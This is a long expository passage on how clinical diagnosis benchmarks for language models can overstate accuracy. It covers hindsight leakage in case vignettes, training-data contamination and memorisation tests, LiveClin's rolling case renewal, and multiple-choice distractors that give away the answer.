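Hospitals do keep such records, and Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used them in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* to build an audit called HindAudit. (This Zhu is not the first author of DiagnosisArena.) They studied benchmarks whose builders turn hospital records into cases, usually starting from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when the patient leaves. As with a case report, the writer usually knows how the case turned out.

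Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one US hospital. They selected 27,489 emergency admissions in the 50 most frequent diagnostic groups, leaving out injuries and mental disorders. For the main comparison they used 1,053 of these admissions and prepared four texts about each patient:

- **Sex and main complaint**, such as "female, weakness".
- **A presentation-time text**, containing the complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency that staff recorded on arrival, plus allergies, past illnesses and family history.
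- **A benchmark-style summary**, which a language model wrote from the hospital record. Its instructions came word for word from DiagGym, an existing simulated clinic for diagnostic agents, and told it to include only information from before the patient reached the hospital.
- **The discharge history**, meaning the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) read one text at a time and ranked the 50 diagnostic groups. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the mean accuracy of the four models' first choices.

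| Text | Main test | Diagnosis terms deleted | Repeat with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Presentation-time text | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

For the same patients with the same diseases, the summaries raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points over the presentation-time text, and the discharge histories raised it by about 20. A benchmark built from the summaries would make the models look more than 1.5 times as accurate as one built from the presentation-time text.

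Deleting diagnosis terms lowered every score by roughly four or five points, but the gaps stayed at 14.8 and 20.3 points. To look for an explanation, Zhu, Li and Mao trained a simple word-based classifier on the summaries. Many of the words it relied on were symptoms or abbreviations that a list of disease names would miss. For example, it associated "melena" (black stools containing digested blood) with bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" with a blocked bowel. Deleting the words for treatments, tests, procedures or the hospital stay, one class at a time, changed the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. Even with all of these classes and the diagnosis terms deleted, it was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% when it used only the main complaint.

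The filter for explicit leakage did not work very well either. The summary-writing model was told not to mention or imply a diagnosis, yet the filter rejected 34.6% of its summaries for stating one. Of the summaries that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word, though some of these words may have described long-standing conditions the patient already knew about. The model that wrote and filtered the summaries was also fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably follow the instructions better. Still, several case-report benchmarks were built in a similar way, by telling a model to extract the vignette and leave out anything revealing.

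The main finding held in several further tests. Before repeating the experiment on 1,091 other patients from the same hospital, the researchers wrote down that success would require both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Rewriting the presentation-time text as a narrative added only 1.5 points, so the gaps did not arise simply because the models read prose better. The wording of the prompt made more difference. With another prompt, tested on one model, the gaps shrank to 10.0 points for the summaries and 7.1 for the discharge histories.

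The gap also varied by disease. The summaries helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure, including intestinal obstruction (48 points) and stroke caused by a blocked artery (34 points). They gave no advantage for groups such as headache or nausea and vomiting, where the patient's complaint is practically the diagnosis. Each group had only 10 to 31 patients, so the individual figures are rough.

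In another test, six models acted as agents that could request up to eight examinations before answering, and they received the real results. This narrowed the gaps, but the agents still scored 7.2 points higher when they started from a summary and 12.5 points higher with a discharge history. Only Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B swapped places in the ranking. Leaky text may therefore distort measured accuracy more than it distorts comparisons between models. However, the six agents differed a good deal in ability, and Zhu, Li and Mao did not test whether closely matched models would keep their order.

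Builders of interactive benchmarks have worried more about leakage through simulated test results than through the case text. When an agent requests a test that the real patient never had, a simulator has to make up the result, often with access to the final diagnosis. Giving the simulator the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing. However, an exploratory analysis of 175 patients suggested that simulated results can raise the score of an agent that depends on them, so the question remains open. Ordinary multiple-choice questions have no simulator, so the finding about the case text is the relevant one for them.

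### How much of the gap is hindsight

Zhu, Li and Mao call the gap an upper bound on hindsight, because their presentation-time text lacks what an emergency doctor would learn by asking an arriving patient what happened, when it started and what made it worse. MIMIC-IV contains no notes from that conversation. The summaries and discharge histories do describe the course of the illness, so part of their advantage comes from information a doctor could have obtained by asking ordinary questions at the bedside.

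In their invented example, a 68-year-old woman arrives with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary written afterwards adds that she had had black, tarry stools for two days and was taking ibuprofen every day for knee pain. Both details point to bleeding in the gut. A reader can't tell from the summary whether she reported them on arrival, which would make them fair evidence. They may have come up only later, or the writer may have picked them out of a long list of complaints because the bleeding had made them important.

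The 14-point gap is thus the sum of two effects of unknown size, hindsight and the missing conversation. Hindsight may account for very little of it. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that a name filter makes a text safe, since the gap appeared even with the names deleted.

The bound is slightly uncertain because the past illnesses and family history in the presentation-time text also came from the discharge summary, and 32% of these texts contained a diagnosis term. If hindsight had already raised the score on this text, the gap would understate the total effect. The bias is probably small, because the score was hardly better than with sex and main complaint alone.

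These numbers may not hold for case reports. The patients in MIMIC-IV had common emergencies, and clinicians wrote their discharge summaries to document care for colleagues. A case report's author chooses an unusual patient and a lesson, then has months to decide which details serve that lesson, which could make hindsight leakage worse. But some authors deliberately hold back the answer, as in the NEJM case conferences, which are written as puzzles. Models in this experiment also had to choose among 50 groups, whereas many case-report benchmarks offer four options. With fewer options, the same clue could help more or less, depending on whether it also fits the distractors.

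Zhu, Li and Mao warn that rare diseases may behave differently. They cite a 2026 audit of rare-disease diagnosis by Yang and colleagues as the closest earlier work, and report that it showed language models infer rare diagnoses from traces of treatment in the clinical narrative. In HindAudit, by contrast, deleting treatment words made almost no difference to the classifier. The two findings are compatible because a common emergency often has typical symptoms and receives treatment that many other conditions share, while a rare disease may have one specific drug, and mentioning it can be enough to reveal the diagnosis.

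### Traces left by the masks

Masking diagnosis terms can create new clues. When Zhu, Li and Mao replaced these terms with a placeholder, their word-based classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% on the original summaries to 52.5%. Deleting the terms gave 49.5%. The discharge histories showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 55.9% on the original text, 57.4% with placeholders and 55.8% with deletions.

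They think the placeholders showed how often, and where, the original text had named the diagnosis. A long-standing illness may come up five times in a patient's history, but a sudden one won't be named until it happens. A classifier can learn this difference without seeing any disease names. The words around a placeholder can also give away the diagnosis. In the invented report, "a gluten-free diet for" followed by a placeholder leaves few candidates, and so does a placeholder followed by "herpetiformis" if the masking tool caught only half of the name.

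Using placeholders instead of deletions hardly affected the language models in the experiment. The gap between summaries and presentation-time texts was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 15.3 and 15.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. This is mildly reassuring for MMRareBench, which uses placeholders and tests language models. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to train a model on masked cases, because the model could learn the pattern during training, as the classifier could.

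Deleting the name of the diagnosis can leave a broken sentence that shows where the name was. A language model would repair the grammar, but it would have access to the diagnosis, so its choice of words could introduce hindsight.

### Recovering what doctors knew at the time

For benchmarks based on hospital records, Zhu, Li and Mao recommend building cases from information that staff documented on arrival, or at least reporting a score on such information alongside the main one. Builders who use case reports can seldom do this, since the report is usually the only account they have. They could cut the text after the first visit. Perets and colleagues tried something similar by giving GPT-4o only the first fifth of each CUPCase text, and the model kept 87% of its multiple-choice accuracy. But each report's author wrote that first fifth with the diagnosis in mind too. A more convincing test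 would compare published reports with the admission notes for the same patients, which would have to come from hospitals because journals don't print them.

Removing leaked answers from a vignette is not enough if the diagnosis is available elsewhere. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) examined tools that rank rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a reference database, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Some of the database's disease information comes from published case reports, which can include the report on the patient in the test. Using older releases of the database, the researchers found that some of the tools' high accuracy depended on access to that report. Neither the database's general growth nor the removal of evidence for competing diseases had the same effect. The researchers therefore want evaluations to exclude the patient's own report from the reference data and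 limit those data to what was known at the point of care.

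## When the model has already seen the case

A model that read a case report during training may recall the diagnosis even when it has been deleted from the vignette. Many benchmark cases come from PubMed Central, where anyone, including companies collecting training text, can download open-access articles in bulk. Zhu and colleagues note that training data often include journal papers. Developers rarely publish a list of their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a given report was included.

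Benchmarks can also contaminate each other. CUPCase uses reports from BMC journals, which PubMed Central also carries. MedCaseReasoning draws on the same archive, and developers are free to train on the more than 13,000 cases outside its test set. Training on those cases may expose a model to some of the patients in CUPCase, even if its training data contains no CUPCase questions.

### What the model may remember

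Contamination helps only the models that trained on the case, so it can distort a ranking more easily than a giveaway sentence in the vignette, which helps every test-taker, including doctors. Suppose two models can each solve 50% of the cases unaided, and one has also memorized the answers to a random 10%. That model will score 55%, and better editing of the vignettes won't remove the difference.

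How much this matters depends on what the model has kept from its training. The table uses the invented patient with dermatitis herpetiformis.

| What the model learned | Example | Is it a fair way to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | The vignette, its four options and the key, C | No |
| The source report | The 36-year-old woman with blisters on her elbows and knees and years of bloating had dermatitis herpetiformis | No, because a new patient has no published report |
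| Ordinary medical knowledge | Itchy blisters on the elbows and knees suggest dermatitis herpetiformis | Yes |

Shuffling the options makes a memorised answer letter useless, and rewording the vignette makes the exact question harder to recognise. Neither change does much to stop a model from recalling the case report itself, because the vignette still contains the patient's age and unusual combination of symptoms.

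For very rare diseases, it is hard to separate recall of a report from medical knowledge. If journals have published only three cases of a disease, a model trained on all three has about as much information as most specialists. It could diagnose the third patient by reasoning well from the other two cases or by recognising the report, and its answer would be the same.

### Models that can search the web

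A model that can search the web during the test may find the original report by searching for the unusual findings in the vignette, and the report's title often includes the diagnosis. Using cases published after the model was trained therefore offers little protection. The benchmark's own files may also be online, as they are for DiagnosisArena and LiveClin.

Doctors look things up, so banning search makes the test less realistic. Reading about similar patients is fair, but a doctor with a new patient could never find that patient's own published report. Evaluators can block the source article and the benchmark's files, then check the search logs for copies they missed. They can also report a second score with search turned off. Comparing the two scores shows how much the model depends on search.

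### Comparing older and newer cases

A model's training cut-off is the date at which its training data end. If the model does better on cases published before that date than on later ones, it may have memorized some of the earlier ones.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern while building DiagnosisArena. They collected 690 reports published in *JAMA* and *NEJM* between 2022 and 2024. The accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stayed roughly level across those years. Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on reports from 2024, which the team took to mean that its training data might include earlier ones. On the finished benchmark, scores fluctuated more from year to year but showed no clear trend over a decade. The team concluded that contamination was "exceedingly rare".

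That conclusion is too strong, partly because the samples were small. Suppose a model solves 30% of new cases but 37% of older ones, because it also remembers 10% of the older cases. With 230 cases per year, a standard significance test comparing two years would detect this difference only a little more than a third of the time. The finished benchmark has about 110 cases per year, and Zhu and colleagues report no significance tests for either comparison.

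A flat trend is also weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the cases if most of them predate the cut-off, because a model trained on every report from the decade would show no drop either. The difficulty filter is another problem, because any cases that its three models had memorized would have been among the first removed.

Wang and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy on newer cases in a pilot study for LiveClin. They made 200 sets of questions for each half-year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its training cut-off and almost 10 percentage points lower on cases from after it. They attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. These are separate problems, since a model with outdated knowledge can fail on a new case that depends on a recent discovery.

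With 200 sets per period, the 95% margin of error on a difference of this size is about 10 points either way. The 45.0% is also the highest score among the earlier periods, so comparing it with the later score tends to exaggerate the drop. Other models showed a similar pattern, but this is weaker support than it seems because they all answered the same questions and would all do worse if the newest cases happened to be harder. Journals may have changed what they accept, for example, or the archive may have added journals with more difficult cases. Physicians did not check the pilot questions, so question quality may have varied too.

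Adding a model with an earlier training cut-off is one way to separate contamination from difficulty.

| Model | Cases from 2024 | Cases from 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data up to the end of 2024 | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Trained on data up to the end of 2023 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |

The older model could not have seen the cases from either year, so contamination cannot explain its 7-point drop. If harder cases affect both models equally, only the remaining 3 points of the newer model's drop could be due to contamination or to medical knowledge it picked up in 2024. A few hundred cases would be too few to measure such a small effect reliably.

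Publication dates are also an imprecise guide to when a case became public. A report in a January 2025 issue may have been online months earlier, and its authors may have presented the case at a conference before that.

### Asking the model to complete the text

A more direct test is to give the model the first half of a question and ask it to write the second half. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used a test of this kind, called MELD, in their 2023 evaluation of GPT-4 on medical exams. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn the model's version into the original.

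A long, nearly exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so MELD has high precision, which means the model has probably seen the questions that MELD flags. MELD's recall, the share of seen questions that it flags, is unknown because outsiders don't have a list of what the model has seen. MELD may miss the woman with the blisters, for example, if the model learned that she had dermatitis herpetiformis but can't reproduce any sentence about her. In many case-report benchmarks, a language model also rewrote the vignette, so the test would have to use the original report's wording.

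Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on exam questions, which many websites copy. They gave 12 models the first halves of 180 questions to complete, once with the dataset's name and once without it. If the models had memorised the questions, the name should have helped them reproduce the second halves. The average overlap with the real second half was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 2,160 completions in each condition, 10 matched the original nearly word for word with the name and 4 without it.

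In a looser test on 2,576 exam questions, the models saw only the answer options and had to reconstruct each question. An LLM judge decided whether the result matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%. These rates may overstate memorisation, because the options can reveal what a question is about. Anyone who sees dermatitis herpetiformis, linear IgA disease, bullous pemphigoid and scabies can guess that the patient has an itchy rash, probably with blisters.

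Two AI raters read 120 of the successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 of them could be worked out from the options and textbook knowledge. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. However, the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details, which made such details less likely to appear.

On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. They may have remembered the questions they could reconstruct, or some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. The second explanation fits better, because when the researchers compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association; *p* = 0.43).

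Memorisation probably adds little to these exam scores, because excluding the questions a model could reconstruct lowers its accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, from 82.3% to 81.0%. The study doesn't report how often models can reconstruct new questions that they can't have seen, so it's unclear how much of the 26.8% is due to memory.

The finding may not carry over to case reports, which probably appear on fewer websites than popular exam questions and so should be harder to memorise word for word. But a report's title often combines the diagnosis with the patient's most unusual feature, and a model could remember the title without the rest of the text.

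### Rewriting the case

Researchers can also rewrite a case and see whether the score falls. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DyReMe, a system that generates new diagnostic questions from existing ones. It starts from consultation data and synthetic patients, mostly in Chinese, rather than case reports.

DyReMe uses GPT-4.1 to add a misleading element to each case, such as a patient who suggests the wrong diagnosis or mentions an irrelevant past illness. It then rewrites the question in the words a patient might use, and a checking step sends faulty questions back for revision. The models answer in free response. The table compares their accuracy on the original cases, on DyReMe's versions and on versions from Self-Evolving, an existing method that mostly rephrases the questions and adds some noise. Each figure averages how often the right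 diagnosis is the model's first choice, among its first three and among its first five.

| Model | Original cases | Self-Evolving | DyReMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9% | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 67.1% | 57.9% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that public benchmarks overestimate what models can do, partly because of contamination. The drop in scores on DyReMe isn't good evidence of contamination, though, because its questions are also harder. A wrong suggestion from the patient could mislead a model that had never seen the original case. The questions became considerably easier when the researchers left out the misleading elements.

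Self-Evolving comes closer to testing only whether models remember the wording, and it hardly changed the scores. Either the models had not memorised these questions, or they recognised them despite the new wording.

A stronger test would change the correct answer. Suppose the vignette about the invented patient includes the biopsy. IgA deposits are granular in dermatitis herpetiformis but form a continuous line in linear IgA disease. An editor could change the deposits from granular to linear, adjust any details that no longer fit, and make linear IgA disease the correct answer. A model that still chose dermatitis herpetiformis might be reproducing the published diagnosis. It might also have misread the biopsy, so researchers would need to make the same change to unpublished cases and compare error rates.

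### How LiveClin stays ahead of the cut-off

To prevent contamination, LiveClin uses only case reports from the first half of 2025. Wang and colleagues sorted the reports into 72 disease groups. OpenAI's o3 then turned each report into a short description of the patient on arrival, followed by three to six questions with ten options each. Each question can add new findings.

| Step | Cases left |
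|---|---|
| Select up to 30 reports per disease group | 2,150 |
| o3 writes the questions, and a second copy of o3 criticises them until they pass | 2,092 |
| A third copy of o3 rejects faulty sets | 1,869 |
| Physicians review the rest | 1,822 |
| Select up to 20 cases per disease group | 1,407 |

The physicians checked whether each question agreed with the report and gave enough information to work out the answer. A second physician then reviewed the first one's work. This took about 1,770 hours and cost roughly $42,000, far more checking than most case-report benchmarks receive.

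In a trial on 200 reports, questions written by o3 and revised after criticism were about as accurate as questions written by physicians (93.0% and 92.5% passed review). They were also harder. Three older models all solved 38.5% of the physicians' questions but only 5.5% of o3's.

LiveClin's main score is case accuracy, the share of patients for whom a model answers every question correctly. Of the 26 models, o3 scored highest at 35.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 35.5% and the open-weight InternVL3.5-241B at 34.4%. GPT-4o scored 14.7%. These scores look low because one mistake fails the whole case. Cases average 4.7 questions, so a model that got each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would have a case accuracy of about 35%. The questions also cover treatment and complications, so the score doesn't measure diagnosis alone.

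o3 ranked first, but it also wrote the questions and rejected those it labelled unsolvable, which may have left a set that suits it. This effect can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-5 did almost equally well.

For comparison, 78 physicians answered questions on 100 randomly chosen cases in their own specialties. Three attending physicians and three more senior ones worked on each case. The senior physicians had the highest accuracy. Only o3 and GPT-5 did better than the attending physicians, and only slightly. With 100 cases, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't say whether any of the 78 had helped to review the cases. If any had, they would have seen the answers too.

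The plan is to replace all the cases every January and July and to retest existing models on the new set, at an estimated cost of $53,500 each time. Retesting is essential because a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Between editions, a smaller private set is used to check whether developers are tuning their models to the public questions. GPT-5 scored 36.8% on private cases from July 2025 and 34.1% on cases from August, close to its 35.5% on the public set.

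Renewing a benchmark protects against contamination only if people use the latest edition. The 2025 questions are public, so a model trained in 2026 could have been trained on both the questions and the original reports.

### What "without leakage" leaves out

LiveClin's full title calls it a benchmark "without leakage", by which Wang and colleagues mainly mean without contamination. The claim is reasonable for models that have a training cut-off before 2025 and can't search the web. It doesn't cover answer leakage within the questions, because a new case report can reveal its diagnosis as easily as an old one.

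Hindsight leakage is likely because o3 writes the questions with access to the whole report, including the discussion of the diagnosis, even though its instructions say to describe only the patient's initial presentation. In the experiment with hospital records, summaries that a model wrote under similar instructions raised accuracy, but hindsight may explain only part of that gain. Nobody has measured the equivalent effect for LiveClin.

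The two checks by physicians would not reliably catch the problem, because a question that gives away its own answer can still agree with the report and is solvable. The copy of o3 that criticises the questions also assesses their difficulty, which should remove some obvious giveaways, but a set can pass when just over 60% of its questions are demanding enough.

One of LiveClin's published questions reveals too much in its text. A woman whose bone tumour has spread to her spine now has severe back pain running down one leg, and the model must choose the complication that best matches her MRI scan. A doctor could make a good guess without the scan, since a tumour in the spine can press on the nerves to the leg. Reviewers could find such questions by trying to answer them from the text alone.

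## How the wrong options are chosen and how they can reveal the answer

Even when the vignette contains no leaks, the options can give away the correct answer. If three of them are worded like entries in a billing catalogue and the fourth like a doctor's diagnosis, a model can choose the fourth without using any information about the patient. A question can also be unfairly hard if a distractor is as defensible as the correct answer.

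### What a distractor has to do

A good distractor fits part of the case, so a test-taker who overlooks a finding might choose it, but it is wrong on the evidence in the vignette. It also matches the key in wording and level of detail, so test-takers can tell the two apart only by using medical knowledge. The table shows whether five possible distractors for the invented patient meet these criteria when the key is "dermatitis herpetiformis".

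| Possible distractor | Fits part of the case? | Wrong on the evidence? | Matches the key's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear IgA disease | Yes | Only if the vignette includes the biopsy | Yes |
| Scabies | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Wrist fracture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autoimmune blistering disease | Yes | No, it is a broader name for the same illness | No, it is less specific |
| Unspecified contact dermatitis, unspecified cause | Yes | Probably | No, it reads like a billing code |

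The first two requirements can conflict. Linear IgA disease is the hardest distractor to rule out because it can look the same on the skin as the keyed diagnosis, and doctors use a biopsy to tell them apart. But the cleaned vignette omits the biopsy to avoid leaking the answer. The bowel symptoms are then the main reason to prefer the keyed diagnosis, and a careful doctor could defend either answer. A benchmark builder who deletes a test result therefore has to check the distractors again.

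### Ways of making distractors

Alternative diagnoses discussed in the case report usually make plausible wrong options, and the report's author named them in much the same style as the final diagnosis. But the final diagnosis can be more detailed. For example, DiagnosisArena's "Richter's transformation presenting as a penile ulcer" would stand out in any list of ordinary disease names. A report may also discuss too few alternatives to fill a long list of options, in which case the benchmark's builder has to find the rest elsewhere.

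For LiveClin, Wang and colleagues had a model write all nine distractors in each question. Neither of the physicians' two checks covers whether a reader could identify the correct answer from the options alone. The 10% chance level assumes that all nine distractors are plausible. If a test-taker can immediately rule out six of them, a random guess among the remaining four options is right 25% of the time.

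A third method starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between entities, such as a disease and its symptoms. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, used a graph with 17,080 diseases and about four million links. (This is a different Yang from the one who audited rare-disease diagnosis.) Their method has four steps:

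1. A language model lists the medical terms in the question and in the key, and the program finds the matching entries in the graph.
2. Starting from each term in the question, the program follows links from entry to entry. It never steps onto an entry that it matched to the key.
3. At each step it keeps the neighbours whose meaning is closest to the question and the key combined.
4. DeepSeek-V3 reads the resulting paths and writes distractors from them, with instructions to make them misleading but strictly incorrect.

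For the invented patient, a path might lead from blisters to bullous pemphigoid, a distinct competing diagnosis. But the third step brings every path as close to the key as possible, and the second step blocks only the entries that the program identified as the key. A path could therefore end at a synonym or subtype of the key, and only the model's instructions would prevent that term from becoming a distractor.

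Yang and colleagues replaced the wrong options in six existing sets of medical questions, including MedQA and sets from *The Lancet* and NEJM. The table shows average accuracy across the six sets for four of the six models they tested.

| Model | Original distractors | Written directly by a model | Guided by the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.5% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |
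| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 41.3% | 36.4% |

All six models scored 10 to 12 points lower with the graph-guided distractors, which left more room for improvement. Their ranking stayed the same.

Using the graph did not always produce harder distractors. On MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 scored lower with distractors that a model wrote without the graph (65.2%) than with graph-guided ones (70.0%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, both kinds of new distractor made the test easier. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 21.7% with the original options to 30.1% with the graph-guided ones and 37.6% with those written without the graph. The original writers evidently wrote better distractors than the model did. These results come from older models. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports accuracies of 63% to 77% on MedXpertQA for four newer ones.

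Lower accuracy does not prove that the new distractors are better. A model can also lose points by choosing a distractor that is itself correct. If DeepSeek-V3 chose at random between two correct options, about 30% of the questions would need to have a second correct answer to account for the whole 10-point drop in its accuracy. That share seems too high, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop.

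### CUPCase's options

Perets and colleagues chose CUPCase's distractors by the similarity of disease names. GPT-4o-mini had extracted the final diagnosis from each report while cleaning the text. An embedding model converted this diagnosis, and each of the 94,766 descriptions in ICD-10-CM (the American catalogue of diagnosis codes), into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers took the four descriptions closest to the diagnosis, discarded the closest, assuming it was probably the correct disease, and used the other three as distractors.

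The distractors are therefore catalogue descriptions, while the key keeps the wording taken from the report. The paper prints two examples:

| Key | Distractors |
|---|---|
| Gorlin syndrome | Kearns-Sayre syndrome, right eye; Goniosynechiae, right eye; Hurler-Scheie syndrome |
| Hypocomplementemic urticarial vasculitis | Urticaria, unspecified; Vibratory urticaria; Solar urticaria |

Goniosynechiae are adhesions inside the eye. Gorlin syndrome is an inherited condition that causes many skin cancers and jaw cysts. Kearns-Sayre syndrome is a disease of the cells' energy supply that weakens the eye muscles and can affect the heart. The words "right eye" appear because the catalogue codes the disease separately for each eye, and a doctor would be very unlikely to end a case report with that diagnosis. A test-taker who rejected the options that mention an eye would have two left and a 50% chance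 of guessing correctly.

The Gorlin distractors are also medically weak, because their names resemble the correct answer but a doctor would not consider them as alternatives to it. The method might produce a similar distractor for the invented patient. Dermatitis herpetiformis is unrelated to the herpes virus, despite its name, but a search for similar names could well return "Herpesviral vesicular dermatitis".

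The models' scores were high for a set of uncommon cases:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free response (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 76.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 85.7% | 72.7 |
| Meditron-70B | 85.6% | 59.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 82.3% | 59.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 80.1% | 50.7 |
| Meerkat | 77.5% | 51.1 |

GPT-4o still reached 76.8% when it saw only the first fifth of each text, or about 190 tokens for a case of average length. Perets and colleagues see this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis.

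Wording that often gave away the correct answer could also explain the results. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, came within six points of GPT-4o, and all 13 models scored between 77% and 88%. A cue that every model can use would narrow the gaps between them, and it would remain after the builders removed four-fifths of the case.

However, the scores don't prove that models used such a cue. If the distractors are medically far-fetched, a weak model can reject them by reading the case, or perhaps just a short extract. For example, it could rule out a disease of the eye muscles as the diagnosis for a patient with dozens of skin cancers. Leftover disease names and contamination could also help both small and large models.

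The free-response scores can't settle the matter. They use BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Perets and colleagues also calculated it between each key and its distractors, and the averages were 68.0 to 69.5. Nine of the 13 models scored lower than that with their free-text answers. If both calculations used the same settings, answering with a wrong disease from the catalogue would have scored higher than most of the models did.

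### Scoring by the probability of the text

The way Perets and colleagues scored most of the models could strengthen a wording cue. Only GPT-4o and MedLM-Large replied with a letter. For the other models, the option with the most probable text counted as the answer, and that probability is a product:

P(option) = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the successive pieces of the disease name, and each p is the probability of that piece given the case and the pieces before it. Each additional piece multiplies the product by a number below 1, and an unexpected piece can reduce it greatly.

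Suppose a model wrongly rates Kearns-Sayre syndrome as twice as likely as Gorlin syndrome, giving "Kearns-Sayre syndrome" a probability of 0.2% and "Gorlin syndrome" 0.1%. The distractor also contains the words "right eye", and the model gives them only a 1% chance of coming next because people seldom write them there. The whole distractor then has a probability of 0.002%, which is 50 times lower than that of "Gorlin syndrome", so the program records "Gorlin syndrome" as the model's answer. The model gets a point for a question it would have answered wrongly if it had written the diagnosis itself.

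Probability scoring can also work against the correct answer. CUPCase's correct answers are up to 86 tokens long, and a long answer can lose to a short distractor. Dividing an option's log probability by its length reduces the bias in both directions, but Perets and colleagues describe no such adjustment. Probability scoring can't explain all the high scores, since GPT-4o scored highest and answered by letter.

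Researchers could find out whether models identify the correct answer by its wording or because the distractors are implausible. They would rewrite all four options in the same style, for example by giving the correct answer its catalogue name or by naming the distractors as a doctor would, and then test the models with and without the cases. The table shows what each explanation predicts for GPT-4o.

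| Test | If the wording gives away the key | If the distractors just don't fit the case |
|---|---|---|
| Options only, original wording | Well above 25% | Close to 25% |
| Options only, same style | Close to 25% | Close to 25% |
| Case and options, same style | Below 87.9% | About 87.9% |

The predictions are less clear-cut than this, because goniosynechiae would be an odd subject for a case report in any style, and a model could use that fact without seeing the case. The shortest text Perets and colleagues tested was the first fifth of the case, so their results don't include an options-only score.

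### Answering without seeing the case

An options-only test shows whether the options contain usable information about the key. If a model stays at chance level, it can't find the key from the options alone. If it scores higher, and its preference for certain positions isn't the reason, something about the options is helping it. This can happen in three ways:

- **Wording.** The key may be longer, more specific or in a different style.
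- **Frequency.** Some diseases are the correct answer more often than others, in exams or in the medical literature.
- **Inferring the question.** The options may reveal what the hidden question asks, and the model then answers it.

A model's score from the options alone can be much larger than the amount that leakage adds to its full score. Suppose the options reveal the answer in 20% of a benchmark's four-option questions. A model that guesses on the rest scores 20% + 80% × 1/4 = 40% without the cases. If the same model can solve 75% of questions by reading the case, whether or not the options reveal the answer, its full score is 20% + 80% × 75% = 80%. The options-only score is half the full score, but leakage has added only five points, because the model would have solved most of the leaked questions from the case anyway.

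*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions for several kinds of fault. To try to separate real shortcuts from harmless inference, it shows three models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the hidden question. An LLM judge then compares the guessed question with the real one. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer but guess the question wrong.

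In one example, the options are styrofoam, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it may infer from the options that the question is about recycling and answer that question, which requires some of the intended knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models chose the correct answer without seeing the question 83% of the time, but the toolkit detected shortcuts in only 6% of the questions.

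Balepur and colleagues did not specifically audit medical benchmarks, and their distinction needs adapting for diagnosis. The hidden question is nearly always "What is the most likely diagnosis?", so it is easy to guess, but the model still lacks the patient's details. The options for the invented patient suggest an itchy rash, but that fits more than one of them. An options-only score well above chance is therefore more worrying for a diagnosis benchmark than for TruthfulQA.

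If a benchmark's builder chose every distractor for its similarity to the correct diagnosis, the correct diagnosis may be the option that most resembles the others, so the options alone could reveal it. A researcher could test this on CUPCase by always choosing the option with the highest average similarity to the other three, using the same embedding model that selected the distractors, and measuring how often that choice is correct.

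### How much frequency reveals

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) measured the effect of answer frequency separately, using the Indian exam set MedMCQA. Its 134,416 training questions have only 65,649 different correct answers. A program that chose whichever option had most often been correct in training, without using the question text, scored 28.1% on 3,842 test questions, against 25.0% for guessing. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the advantage is real but small.

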